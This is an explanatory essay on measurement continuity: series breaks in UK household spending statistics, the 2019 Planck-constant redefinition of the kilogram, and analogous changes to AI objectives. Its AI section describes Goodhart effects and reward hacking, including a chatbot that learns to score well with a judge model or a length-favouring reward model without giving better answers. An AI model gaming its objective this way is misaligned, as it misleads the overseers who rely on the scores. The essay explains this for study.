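# Keeping a measure's meaning constant: SI unit redefinitions, breaks in statistical series, and AI objectives

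## What a measure refers to and how that can change

A measure attaches a number to something in the world according to a rule. Metrologists, the scientists of measurement, maintain the rules for units of the International System of Units (SI), such as the kilogram and the second. National statistical offices maintain the rules for quantities such as prices, unemployment and household spending. Both groups sometimes change their rules because instruments improve, economies change, or an old rule is too vague for a new use. People still compare figures from before and after such a change, which makes sense only if both figures refer to the same thing. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a version of this problem when they train or instruct a system to pursue an objective and later replace part of what defines that objective.

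### Referent, definition, instrument and number

Suppose a family has tracked its monthly spending for twenty years. The family's phrase "what we spend" covers four separate things. The *referent* is the thing in the world being measured, here the purchases the family actually made. The *definition* is the rule for what counts as spending, such as whether to include the mortgage or a loan to a cousin. The *instrument* is whatever turns purchases into a figure, at first a notebook and later a banking app. The *number* is the resulting total, say £2,000 for March.

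The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the field's international vocabulary, defines a "measurand" in its entry *2.3 measurand* as the "quantity intended to be measured". The word "intended" matters because an instrument may respond to something slightly different. In one of the committee's examples, a steel rod's length is specified at 20 °C, but the rod lies in a room at 23 °C. A ruler gives the length at 23 °C, so someone has to correct for the difference. In another, a battery's voltage drops a little because the voltmeter draws current from it. Similarly, writing down every coffee could lead people in the family to buy fewer coffees.

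Definitions also contain only a finite amount of detail. The glossary of NPL India, the country's national measurement laboratory, uses the term "definitional uncertainty" for the part of a measurement's uncertainty that results from this. If the family never decided whether a birthday cheque to a grown-up daughter counts as spending, the March total will remain uncertain however good the bookkeeping is.

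Two measures can have nearly the same name but different definitions. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes two major releases on household expenditure. *Family spending* covers payments that households actually make. *Consumer trends*, which feeds into gross domestic product, also includes "imputed rent", the rent that homeowners would pay if they did not own their homes. In 2024 imputed rent came to almost £276 billion, around 16 percent of the *Consumer trends* total. Only *Family spending* includes mortgage interest. Neither figure is wrong, but anyone who took one year from one release and the next year from the other would find a large change in spending even if households had spent the same amount in both years.

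### Three ways for the number to move

Say the family's total spending goes from £2,000 one March to £2,300 the next. The world may have changed, perhaps because prices rose or a child started eating as much as an adult. The instrument may have changed, if the app records small card payments that nobody wrote in the notebook. Or the definition may have changed, if someone decided to include mortgage interest.

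A little notation shows why the total alone cannot settle the matter. Write S(t, D) for what the family truly spent in year t under definition D, and e for the error of the instrument, so that the recorded number is N = S(t, D) + e. If the family used definition D₁ in year 1 and D₂ in year 2, then

N₂ − N₁ = [S(2, D₁) − S(1, D₁)] + [S(2, D₂) − S(2, D₁)] + [e₂ − e₁]

From left to right, the brackets hold the change in the world, the effect of the new definition and the effect of the new instrument. The family sees only their sum, £300. That sum could come from £300 of extra purchases; from unchanged purchases, with £200 of newly counted mortgage interest and £100 of card payments that were previously missed; or from a real cut of £100 combined with £400 of bookkeeping changes. More years of totals do not help by themselves, because each new total can add new unknowns. The shape of the curve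 does not reliably show the cause either, because a series break, a jump caused by a change of definition or method, can look just like the month in which somebody lost a job.

*Methods of Household Consumption Measurement through Surveys* (Beegle, De Weerdt and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in Tanzania that shows how much a measured figure can depend on the instrument. The experiment randomly assigned eight common questionnaire designs to about 4,000 households, so average consumption should have been much the same in each group. Some designs asked people to recall what they had consumed over a past period, and others used diaries. The benchmark was a closely supervised diary kept by each adult. The other designs recorded between 7 and 28 percent less consumption than the benchmark, except for a seven-day recall over a long list of 58 foods. Collapsing those 58 foods into 11 broad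 categories lowered recorded food consumption by almost 32 percent. The researchers had no independent record of what the households really consumed, so these figures are differences between instruments. The belief that the personal diary comes closest to the truth rests on its design and supervision.

A change of this kind can affect headline figures. Beegle and colleagues describe a South African survey in which real food spending appeared to fall between 2000 and 2005, although the same sources showed overall consumption rising and fewer people reporting hunger. The contradiction arose largely because the survey switched from recall to a diary in 2005. The direction of the error is also hard to predict. An earlier comparison in urban Papua New Guinea found 14 percent more spending per person with a diary than with recall.

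Instruments can also change without anyone deciding to change them. JCGM's entry *4.21 instrumental drift* describes a gradual shift in an instrument's reading that comes from the instrument itself, not from the quantity being measured or any recognised outside influence. Household surveys can drift in a similar way as the people who answer them change. ONS reports that the Living Costs and Food Survey's response rate in Great Britain fell from 54 percent in 2011 to 26 percent in the year to March 2025. People who own their homes outright are over-represented among respondents. Statisticians weight the answers to compensate, which brings the sample much closer to the census on housing tenure but cannot guarantee a match on characteristics that have no benchmark.

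The same survey has kept its title through many changes. *Compliance review of Family Spending statistics* (2026), by the statistics regulator OSR, notes that the UK has surveyed household spending every year since 1957, and in its present form since 2008. Over the past twenty years, the ONS figures have moved from financial years to calendar years and back. Interviewers worked by telephone during the pandemic, until October 2022, and have used a new tool for recording purchases since October 2025. Treating the figures for those years as one continuous series assumes that none of these changes affected the total much.

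When the measuring instrument is a person's judgement, it becomes hard to separate from the definition of what is being measured. Organisational researchers often ask staff to rate something, such as the quality of supervision, before and after a training programme. *On the Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Terborg, 1982) distinguishes two ways such ratings can mislead. In "beta change", respondents have recalibrated the scale, so that a 6 now stands for what used to be a 7. In "gamma change", they have come to mean something different by good supervision. A changed rating could come from either of these or from a real change in the supervisors.

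### Two families of remedy

One remedy is to tie the definition to an *invariant*, something that does not change over time or between places. Metrologists did this in 2019 when they tied the kilogram to the Planck constant. People can then replace their instruments and check each new one against the same constant. A family tracking its spending has no such invariant. It could price an identical shopping list every March, but after twenty years the list would contain things that nobody in the house buys.

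The other remedy is to let the definition or the instrument change and measure the difference this makes. The family could record its spending in both the notebook and the app for three months, a period called an *overlap*. Both records cover the same purchases under the same definition, so any difference between the totals comes from the instruments. If the app gives £100 a month more, the family can allow for that difference when it compares an app year with a notebook year, or it can splice the records, which means using the overlap to convert the old figures to the new basis. Both methods work only as far back as the difference stays at £100 a month, and three months of overlap cannot show whether the notebook missed the same amount fifteen years ago.

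Statistical offices follow the same reasoning at a larger scale. ONS ran a new data-processing system for its spending survey alongside the old one and compared the outputs before adopting it. In July 2026 it moved the survey to a 2018 classification of purchases, and it designed the change so that it could keep delivering figures under the 1999 classification too. SDMX, a standard that statistical agencies use to exchange data, has an entry called *PRE BREAK VALUE* that allows for two observations in the period of a break, one of them produced by the old method. An office may also revise its earlier figures. ONS changed how it measures rents for the 2026 edition of the national accounts, an annual publication that includes revisions to earlier periods.

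### What an AI objective is

An AI objective is whatever people train or instruct an AI system to achieve. If a company wants a chatbot to give its customers useful answers, usefulness is the referent. Engineers can't feed usefulness directly into a training run, so the company needs a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what it wants. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) makes the same point about reward signals, arguing that any signal the system receives is only a proxy for the changes in the environment that its builders care about.

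The objective can take four forms. A *reward function* is a formula that turns recorded events into a score, for example one point for each customer who does not write again within a week. A *reward model* is a model that engineers train on human judgements so that it can score another model's outputs during training. A *judge model* is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that grades outputs against a list of criteria in its instructions. A *written specification* is a text that describes how the system should behave. The parts of the family's spending record have rough counterparts in each:

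| Form of objective | Definition | Instrument | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | The formula | The logs or sensors that supply its inputs | A score |
| Reward model | The guidelines for the human raters, and the raters' own sense of quality | The trained model | A score for each answer |
| Judge model | The grading criteria | The language model that applies them | A grade for each answer |
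| Written specification | The text | The AI system that interprets the text | None, unless somebody grades compliance |

Several ordinary events can change what such an objective refers to. If the company collects fresh ratings and retrains its reward model, the model keeps its name and role but may score an old answer differently. Retraining the chatbot can also change how it interprets a specification whose wording has stayed the same. A new judge may apply "be concise" more strictly than the old one did. Editing the instructions changes the definition openly, but a small edit for clarity may change more than its writer expected.

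The remaining case, a *new ontology*, has no close parallel in the family's accounts. An ontology is the set of objects and properties a system uses to describe the world. De Blanc imagines an agent that understands classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers specified through the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in its description. Nobody has edited the goal, but it is now unclear which states of the world satisfy it.

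De Blanc also works through a case small enough to compute. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then discovers that there are five cells. De Blanc looks for the translation between the two descriptions that makes their predictions about the agent's movements and observations match as closely as possible. The ends of the corridor match up, so the goal still refers to the right-hand end. The middle cell of the new corridor has no counterpart, and the translation splits it almost evenly between the two inner cells of the old one. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same translation would have made the second new cell fully satisfactory and the middle cell about half satisfactory, although the programmer never specified a half-satisfactory cell. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that the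 computation becomes unmanageable for large ontologies.

### Goodhart's law, and drift without optimisation

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

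Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms. The simplest, "regressional", needs only a proxy that equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting the highest scores then also selects for high noise. If quality and noise are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, an answer that scores 10 has an expected quality of only 5. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In the "extremal" case, selection reaches values where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when winds exceed what a gauge can measure. In the "causal" case, acting on the proxy does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could arise with a reward model. Because informative answers tend to be long, the reward model would learn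 to favour length, and training against it would then produce longer answers that are no better. The "adversarial" case involves another party with its own aims, such as the people in colonial India who, as the story goes, bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Pushing a measure too far can either be useless for the goal or damage it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur.

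All four mechanisms require someone to select or intervene. In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, the goal G and the proxy M are fixed functions of the state of the world, and a regulator accepts only states where M is at least some threshold c. The problem worsens as the regulator raises c. What a measure refers to can change without any threshold, because the function M itself changes over time.

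Suppose the chatbot company's supplier withdraws the judge model that graded last year's answers. The company grades the same archived answers with a replacement, and the average falls. The answers have not changed and no system has trained against the new judge, so the fall comes from a change in the standard rather than from Goodhart's law. Now suppose the judge and its criteria stay the same, the chatbot trains against them for months, and grades rise while customers are no better served. This is a Goodhart effect, and the company could reduce it by training less hard against the judge, but that would not correct for a change of judge. If a company replaces the judge during a training run, a higher grade afterwards may come from better answers, a more lenient judge, or a chatbot that has learned to score well with the judge without answering better.

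## Defining the kilogram by the Planck constant

From 1889 until May 2019, a kilogram was by definition the mass of one metal cylinder, the international prototype of the kilogram. The cylinder is 90 percent platinum and 10 percent iridium, and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps it in a vault at Sèvres, near Paris. Davis, a physicist at the US National Bureau of Standards, notes that it was one of three nearly identical cylinders. It became the kilogram because the General Conference on Weights and Measures, the international body that decides on SI units, adopted it. Metrologists use the term *artefact standard* for an object whose own property defines a unit.

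### A standard with nothing to check it against

A balance can only compare one object with another. At intervals of about forty years, BIPM compared the prototype with its official copies and with the prototypes held by member states, and the masses moved apart. Bettin, Fujii and colleagues (2013), in *Precision measurements of the Planck and Avogadro constants*, give the average divergence as 50 micrograms (µg) over a hundred years, or 5 parts in 10⁸ of a kilogram. For a copy that gained 50 µg on the prototype, the weighings establish only that

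(change in the copy) − (change in the prototype) = 50 µg

Comparing the prototype kilogram with one copy gives one equation with two unknowns, the changes in their masses. Adding copies does not help, because the prototype and its six official copies give only six independent differences for seven unknown changes.

By definition, the prototype always had a mass of exactly one kilogram. If it had really lost 50 µg, the mass of an electron and every other quantity with the kilogram in its unit would have appeared to rise by 5 parts in 10⁸. One explanation, from Bettin and colleagues, is that the prototype might be losing contaminants, platinum or iridium.

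Defining the kilogram as the mass of the prototype required a further rule, because the metal gathers surface dirt at about 1 µg a year. Richard (2016) explains in *Foundation for the redefinition of the kilogram* that the prototype's mass counted as one kilogram only immediately after a prescribed cleaning and washing.

In 2014 BIPM weighed its standards against the prototype for the first time since 1992. Stock (2015), in *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition*, reports that washing removed an average of 15 µg from the prototype and its six official copies. After cleaning, the copies' masses had changed by an average of only 1 µg relative to the prototype since the previous comparison, so the earlier trend had not continued. The result would be the same whether all seven masses had stayed constant or had changed by the same amount.

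A shared change of this kind had happened to BIPM's working standards. Between 1992 and 2014, BIPM left the prototype in its safe and used ten working standards to calibrate other countries' standards. All ten lost mass relative to the prototype, by between 18 and 88 µg. BIPM's staff regularly compared them with one another and noticed that some drifted relative to the rest, but those comparisons could not reveal the loss common to all ten. By 2014, the masses BIPM assigned were 35 µg too high. The most heavily used standards had lost the most, which led Stock to suspect wear during weighing.

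### Exchanging the fixed quantity and the measured one

The Planck constant, h, links the energy of a quantum of light to its frequency. Its unit is the joule second, which is the same as kg m² s⁻¹, so any measurement of h needs a known mass. What the experiments determine is the ratio of h to the mass of the prototype, which metrologists write m(K). Call this ratio r:

r = h / m(K)

Before 2019 m(K) was exactly 1 kg, and the ratio gave the Planck constant as h = r × 1 kg. Since then h has been exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ J s, and the same ratio gives the prototype's mass as m(K) = h / r. The relative uncertainty of r was 1 part in 10⁸, and it attaches to whichever quantity people calculate from r. BIPM's *Frequently Asked Questions about the revision of the SI* (2019) sets out the exchange in a table like this one:

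| Quantity | Until 20 May 2019 | Just after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the prototype | Exactly 1 kg, uncertainty 0 | Measured, 1 kg with relative uncertainty 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Planck constant | Measured, relative uncertainty 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | Exact, uncertainty 0 |

The prototype's value stayed at 1 kg because the conference fixed h at the value experiments had measured by taking the prototype as 1 kg. Milton, Williams and Forbes (2009), in *The quantum metrology triangle*, had worked this out ten years earlier. They added a conversion factor between the old and the new kilogram to the equations that connect the physical constants, then solved the equations under several possible definitions. When they fixed h, the factor remained 1 and had the uncertainty that h previously had.

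The mass values assigned to users' weights therefore stayed the same, but their uncertainties grew. For a 1 kg weight, 1 part in 10⁸ is 10 µg. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so an uncertainty of 20 µg before the change became √(20² + 10²), or about 22 µg, after it. The extra 10 µg is common to every weight that takes its value from the prototype, so it cancels when two such weights are compared.

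Fixing a number for h sets the size of its unit without changing nature because, as BIPM explains, any quantity is the product of a number and a unit. The unit of h combines the kilogram, the metre and the second, so the metre and the second need their own definitions. The speed of light, c, fixes the metre, and a frequency of the caesium atom, Δν, fixes the second. Together the three constants determine a mass. A caesium atom has slightly more energy in one of the two states that define the second than in the other, so by E = mc² it is also slightly heavier, by hΔν/c². One kilogram is about 1.4755 × 10⁴⁰ times that difference.

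Some metrologists would have preferred to fix the mass of an atom, which is easier to picture. The choice hardly mattered for mass measurement, because the ratio of h to the mass of a carbon-12 atom has an uncertainty below 4.5 parts in 10¹⁰. Electrical metrologists argued for h, since fixing it together with the charge of the electron would give exact values to two constants they use every day.

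### Weighing with electricity

A *realisation* is an experiment that turns the written definition of a unit into an actual mass, voltage or time interval. For the kilogram, one such experiment is the Kibble balance, named after the physicist Bryan Kibble. Its main part is a coil of wire of length l that hangs in a magnetic field of strength B. BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kilogram in the SI* (2021), the official guide to realising the unit, describes two modes of operating the balance.

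In the weighing mode, a current I through the coil produces a force that balances the weight of a mass m, where g is the local acceleration due to gravity:

mg = IBl

In the moving mode, the operators take the current away and move the coil through the same field at a speed v, which induces a voltage U:

U = vBl

The product Bl is very hard to measure directly. Earlier balances of this type relied on tedious calculations of the coil's geometry, and those calculations limited their accuracy. Kibble's moving mode removes the need for them, because Bl has the same value in both equations and drops out when they are combined:

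mgv = IU

The left side is mechanical power and the right side electrical power, although at no point does the apparatus convert one into the other.

The next step brings in h. The operators pass the current through a resistor of resistance R and measure the voltage V across it, so that I = V/R. They measure both voltages by the Josephson effect, which occurs when microwaves strike two superconductors separated by a thin insulating layer. Each such junction gives a voltage of fh/2e, where f is the microwave frequency and e the charge of the electron. They measure the resistor by the quantum Hall effect, in which the resistance of a very thin, cold layer of electrons in a strong magnetic field takes only the values h/pe², with p a whole number. With n₁ and n₂ junctions at frequencies f₁ and f₂:

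U = n₁f₁h/2e, V = n₂f₂h/2e, R = h/pe²

IU = UV/R = (n₁n₂f₁f₂h²/4e²) × (pe²/h) = pn₁n₂f₁f₂h/4

The charge of the electron cancels, which leaves

m = pn₁n₂f₁f₂h / 4gv

The Josephson constant is K_J = 2e/h and the von Klitzing constant is R_K = h/e², so e cancels in the product K_J²R_K = 4/h. The Kibble balance's equation for the mass m therefore contains only h, whole numbers, frequencies, a speed and an acceleration. Before 2019, laboratories put a known mass on the balance and solved for h, whereas now they use the fixed value of h to solve for m.

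The electrical quantum effects contribute little of the uncertainty. Gupta (2022), in *Measuring inertial mass with Kibble balance*, reproduces a typical error budget totalling 12.8 parts in 10⁹, of which voltage accounts for less than 1 part. The largest contributions come from the test mass, whose surface takes up and releases gases, followed by the alignment of the apparatus, the resistor and gravity. Laboratories keep working on such problems, and *The watt or Kibble balance* notes that they rarely publish two results from exactly the same instrument. Such frequent changes to an artefact standard would have changed the unit, but laboratories can modify a Kibble balance freely as long as they can show that it still satisfies the equation.

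### Counting the atoms in a sphere

The second method avoids electricity altogether. Its object is a nearly perfect sphere of crystalline silicon with a mass of about 1 kg. The atoms in a silicon crystal sit in a regular lattice of tiny cubes, with eight atoms to each cube. If the sphere has volume V and each cube has an edge of length a, the number of atoms is

N = 8V/a³

and the mass of the sphere is N times the mass of one silicon atom, m(Si). Physicists know the ratio m(Si)/h much more accurately than either quantity in kilograms, so they write

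m = hN × m(Si)/h

Atomic recoil is one source of such ratios. When an atom absorbs a photon of wavelength λ, it gains momentum h/λ and recoils at speed u, so h/λ equals the atom's mass times u. The ratio of h to that mass is therefore λu, whose units do not include the kilogram. Physicists have measured this ratio for caesium and rubidium atoms, and they know the relative masses of different atoms very precisely.

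Bettin and colleagues describe the demanding measurements needed to apply this simple formula. Each sphere is 93.7 mm across and has a volume of about 431 cm³. Each lattice cube is about 543 picometres along an edge, so the sphere contains roughly 2.15 × 10²⁵ atoms. To find the volume to 1 part in 10⁸, the researchers need the average diameter to within 0.3 nanometres, about the spacing of the atoms. They measure the lattice by sliding one thin silicon crystal past others in an X-ray beam and counting the regular rises and falls in intensity.

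Natural silicon is a mixture of three isotopes, and nobody had managed to measure their proportions accurately enough. The project therefore commissioned silicon that was more than 99.995 percent silicon-28, so that errors in measuring the remainder hardly mattered. The researchers also correct for the surface oxide layer, impurities and missing atoms in the lattice. Temperature also matters, because silicon's volume grows by nearly 8 parts in 10⁹ for each thousandth of a degree.

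Almost none of the errors on this list could also occur in a Kibble balance, so agreement between the two methods is informative. BIPM's working standards agreed with one another partly because they were wearing away together, whereas there is no reason to expect a misaligned coil and a misjudged oxide layer to produce the same error. The sphere also tests an assumption used in the balance method, that the Josephson and quantum Hall formulas hold exactly. Milton and colleagues added possible corrections to both formulas and looked at experiments that could constrain them. One of these, which charged a capacitor with a counted number of electrons, had an uncertainty of 9.2 parts in 10⁷, about ninety times the 1 part in 10⁸ that measurements of h had reached by 2017. Before 2019, however, both methods relied on weights calibrated at BIPM, so the 35 µg error could affect both.

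### Conditions fixed in advance

In 2005 five prominent metrologists proposed redefining the kilogram immediately. Users of weights would have kept treating the prototype as exactly 1 kg by convention, although its mass in the new SI would have been uncertain. Richard describes the opposition from mass metrologists, who had a strong reason to wait because the balance and silicon results then differed by nearly 1 part in 10⁶, or about a milligram in a kilogram. Manufacturers of weighing instruments and the bodies that oversee legal metrology were also worried, and their concerns shaped the limits later set on uncertainty.

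The committee responsible for mass set four conditions in 2013. At least three independent experiments, covering both methods, had to give consistent values of h with uncertainties of at most 5 parts in 10⁸. At least one had to reach 2 parts in 10⁸. Laboratories had to compare the masses used in these experiments as directly as possible with the prototype, which was the purpose of the 2014 campaign. Finally, the procedures for realising the new kilogram and passing it on to users had to be validated.

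The third condition soon proved useful. An error of 35 µg is 3.5 parts in 10⁸, more than the second condition allowed for a whole experiment. *Model uncertainty and reference value of the Planck constant* (Mana, 2016) reports that after the 2014 campaign, metrologists corrected the masses used to calculate the values of h. Without the correction, the error could have been carried into the new kilogram.

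An earlier version of the first condition required agreement "at the 95 % level of confidence", according to *The New Kilogram Definition and its Implications for High-Precision Mass Tolerance Classes*. Metrologists at a 2012 workshop found this ambiguous. The 2013 text required only "consistent values" and did not specify a test for consistency.

Laboratories rehearsed the change in a 2016 pilot study. It was a *parallel run*, in which people collect data by the old and new methods side by side. BIPM had just linked its working standards to the prototype again, so it could compare masses under the existing definition with masses from the experiments that would realise the new one. According to the protocol from BIPM (2015), laboratories measured one set of weights to test the realisations themselves and another to test the steps by which a value passes from a standard in a vacuum to a stainless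 steel weight in air. Participants had to use the procedures they intended to use after the redefinition, so the study covered routine practice as well as the experiments' best performance.

### Choosing the number

A task group of CODATA, an international committee that publishes recommended values of the physical constants, chose the value of h using results accepted for publication by 1 July 2017. Wood and Pachucki (2017), in *Report on the Meeting of the CODATA Task Group on Fundamental Constants*, describe the data as "somewhat inconsistent". The best Kibble balance result, from Canada, had an uncertainty of 9.1 parts in 10⁹. A new silicon crystal gave a value about 29 parts in 10⁹ above the one CODATA chose, with an uncertainty of 12 parts in 10⁹, and nobody could find the cause of the difference. *Measurement of the Planck constant* reports the US balance's result as 6.626069934 ×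 10⁻³⁴ J s, about 33 parts in 10⁹ below CODATA's value, with an uncertainty of 13 parts in 10⁹.

The task group multiplied the uncertainties of all eight measurements by 1.7 to make the measurements compatible, which raised the uncertainty of the combined value from 6 to 10 parts in 10⁹. The five best measurements then had uncertainties of 15, 20, 23, 34 and 42 parts in 10⁹, so the data still met the limits set in 2013.

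CODATA's previous recommended value of h, from 2014, was 6.626070040 × 10⁻³⁴ J s. The value used in the redefinition, 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ J s, was 17 parts in 10⁹ higher. If the conference had fixed the 2014 value, the prototype's mass, m(K) = h/r, would have been about 17 µg below a kilogram according to the 2017 data. This exceeds the 10 µg uncertainty the conference accepted, so three more years of measurement improved the unit's continuity.

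The task group also had to decide how many digits of the Planck constant to keep. It kept enough for the prototype's mass to remain 1 kg. One digit fewer would have changed that mass by about 8 µg, and two fewer by about 23 µg.

### The case against the 2017 value

Pavese (2018), in *On the revised SI*, argues that the last digits of the new number have no firm experimental support, because a future measurement could easily contradict them. He complains that nobody had openly discussed whether metrologists should fix digits they did not know or accept a small jump in the unit. He also doubts that CODATA, a scientific committee that estimates constants, should have been making what was partly a regulatory decision about continuity.

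Pavese's objection to the data is more serious. Multiplying everyone's uncertainty by 1.7 makes sense if the laboratories all underestimated their random errors. If one laboratory's result is biased, the multiplication makes the disagreement look acceptable and leaves the bias in the average. Pavese points out that estimates of h had risen over time, and he cites a separate statistical analysis in which the trend pointed towards the high result from silicon. The recommended value had risen by 71 parts in 10⁹ between 2010 and 2014, and then by another 17. Mana's analysis of the earlier data gives Pavese some support, since it found an 85 percent probability that at least one laboratory had understated its uncertainty. Pavese wanted the redefinition to start later than May 2019, after further independent analyses.

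The main defence, which Pavese quotes from a paper by Possolo and colleagues, is that 10 parts in 10⁹ fairly stated the uncertainty and was small enough for routine mass calibration to continue without a visible break. BIPM adds that a "wrong" number for h would only mean that the prototype's mass is not exactly 1 kg. If the high silicon result is correct, for example, its mass is about 29 µg below a kilogram.

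The defence is a good answer to the complaint about digits, since a definition needs an exact number and a rounder one would have created a known jump to avoid a possible one. It is less helpful in explaining why the experiments disagreed, and laboratories still pass on an agreed average, the *consensus value*, because their realisations do not match closely enough. But an error in the fixed number would only put a single step, of unknown size, between masses measured before and after May 2019, without making the kilogram drift afterwards.

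### The step in the electrical units

Electrical measurements did change in 2019. Since 1990, laboratories had used conventional values of the Josephson and von Klitzing constants, which made their results comparable with one another but slightly different from true SI volts and ohms. Before the redefinition, *A precise instrument to determine the Planck constant, and the future kilogram* had shown this gap by reporting a value of h 148 parts in 10⁹ above the one implied by the 1990 conventions, with an uncertainty of 34 parts in 10⁹.

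Fixing the values of h and e also fixed the Josephson and von Klitzing constants, so laboratories stopped using the conventional values of those constants. On 20 May 2019, the measured value of any given voltage rose by about 0.1 parts per million and that of any given resistance by about 0.02 parts per million. This added 1 microvolt to the value of a 10-volt reference and 0.2 milliohms to that of a 10,000-ohm resistor. BIPM's *Information for users about the redefinition of the SI* (2019) advised the vast majority of users to do nothing, but laboratories working at the highest accuracy had to adjust the values of their standards.

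Metrologists could not have avoided this step without creating another, because the practical volt of 1990 and the SI volt were already different units and the new volt could be continuous with only one of them. Because the old and new values of the constants are all exact numbers, anyone can convert a reading from 2018 without adding uncertainty.

### Is the constant constant?

BIPM describes the Planck constant as a true invariant. No experiment can confirm this for h alone, because measuring h means comparing it with something else, and since 2019 its value in SI units has been fixed by definition. Experiments can test only whether dimensionless quantities, which have the same value in any system of units, stay constant. One is the fine-structure constant, about 1/137, which combines e, h, c and the electric constant and sets the strength of electromagnetic forces. The new SI does not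 fix its value, and physicists still measure it.

The most sensitive tests compare atomic clocks of different kinds. Their frequencies depend on the fine-structure constant to different degrees, so a drift in the constant would slowly change the ratio of two clocks' frequencies. Such comparisons have found no drift, to within a few parts in 10¹⁸ a year. For the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, the limit is a few parts in 10¹⁷ a year. The masses of the platinum cylinders drifted apart by about 5 parts in 10¹⁰ a year, over ten million times as fast as the weaker limit. Nobody has shown that h cannot change, but physicists have looked very hard for the changes in pure numbers that would make a change in h matter.

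A Kibble balance is a much less sensitive test than the clocks. In effect, it measures an object's mass as a dimensionless multiple of hΔν/c². If that multiple changed for one cylinder, the likely cause would be dirt or wear, but if it changed by the same proportion for cylinders and silicon spheres, metrologists would have to suspect the constants or the balance. At an uncertainty of 1 part in 10⁸, a balance would need a very long time to detect any change that the clocks had missed. However, it can now show whether the prototype itself is stable, which is why BIPM still stores the cylinder under the same conditions as before.

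Gupta considers a speculative cosmology in which constants change in a way that no Kibble balance could detect. In it, h grows in proportion to c² and the gravitational constant G in proportion to c³, while atomic masses and frequencies stay the same. The quantity hΔν/c² therefore does not change, and Gupta shows that the balance would always give the same mass for the same object. A version of the balance that measured resistance to acceleration instead of weight could not detect the change either. Gupta maintains that astronomical observations support this cosmology. But the fine-structure constant stays the same in it by assumption, and so does Gm²/hc, the pure number that expresses the strength of gravity between two particles of mass m. If the constants did vary in this way, a mass recorded in kilograms today would still be comparable with one recorded a century from now.

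## The kilogram in practice: disagreeing experiments and an agreed average

Since May 2019, any national laboratory with a working Kibble balance or silicon sphere can in principle produce its own kilogram from the fixed value of h. The definition is exact, but each experiment has its own errors, so two laboratories can both follow it and still assign different masses to the same weight. Under the old system, a change in the prototype affected every country's values equally, so those values still agreed.

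Some of the eight measurements of h behind the new definition differed by as much as four standard uncertainties, according to Stock and Davidson (2026) in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*. A standard uncertainty is roughly the error that a laboratory expects in its own result. Enlarging the uncertainties had allowed CODATA to choose a value of h, but it did not bring the experiments' results any closer together. Davidson and Stock (2021) estimated in *Beginning of a new phase of the dissemination of the kilogram* that two laboratories' kilograms could differ by up to 70 µg.

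In 2017 the Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM), the international committee responsible for mass, therefore asked all laboratories to pass on an agreed average, the consensus value, instead of their own kilograms. They would do this until the stated uncertainties could explain the spread of results. BIPM points out that the purpose was to deal with the inconsistency, not to reduce the uncertainty of the kilogram.

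### Comparing the laboratories' kilograms

Laboratories compared their realisations of the kilogram in 2019, 2021 and 2024, in exercises called key comparisons. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest, which had ten participants. Each laboratory used its own realisation to measure the mass of one or two 1 kg weights, which it then sent to BIPM. It also weighed them against a stable standard before they left and after they returned. If a weight's mass had changed, BIPM corrected the laboratory's value by half the change, because nobody knew when the change had happened. Fifteen of the eighteen weights changed by less than 10 µg. One steel weight from China gave a result that differed by 195 µg from the result for the same laboratory's other weight. Nobody could find the cause, and the laboratory agreed to withdraw the steel weight's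 result.

BIPM's staff then compared all the weights with a single platinum-iridium cylinder, measuring 468 mass differences in total. These weighings had uncertainties of only a few micrograms, against 12 to 54 µg for the realisations. For each laboratory i, they calculated

Δᵢ = (mass according to the laboratory's realisation) − (mass according to BIPM's working standards)

BIPM's working standards still carry the mass of the old prototype, so Δᵢ shows how far a laboratory's kilogram departs from the old one. The comparison's result is a weighted mean, in which uᵢ is the uncertainty of Δᵢ:

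mean = Σ(Δᵢ/uᵢ²) / Σ(1/uᵢ²)

Precise experiments therefore count for much more than imprecise ones. Canada's Kibble balance, with an uncertainty of 11.8 µg, had about 30 percent of the total weight in the average, and Switzerland's, with 54.1 µg, had little more than 1 percent. The mean was −10.7 µg with an uncertainty of 6.4 µg. Without the Canadian result it would have been about −19 µg, so the mean depends heavily on whether that laboratory has judged its uncertainty correctly.

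The main disagreement has been between this Canadian balance and the silicon spheres of the German national laboratory, PTB. The table gives results in micrograms, relative to BIPM's working standards:

| | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian Kibble balance | −3.4 | +3.8 | +9.5 |
| German silicon spheres | −39.9 | −46.3 | −18.5 |
| Gap between them | 36.5 | 50.1 | 28.0 |
| Weighted mean of all counted results | −18.8 | −15.2 | −10.7 |

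Metrologists use a chi-squared test to check whether a set of results is consistent. They divide each laboratory's deviation from the mean by its uncertainty, square the quotients and add them up. Davidson and Stock report that the 2019 results passed, although the two most precise ones, from Canada and Germany, disagreed. Results can pass despite such a disagreement because laboratories with large uncertainties add little to the total but raise the limit above which the results fail. In 2024 the total was 5.5, below the limit of 16.9.

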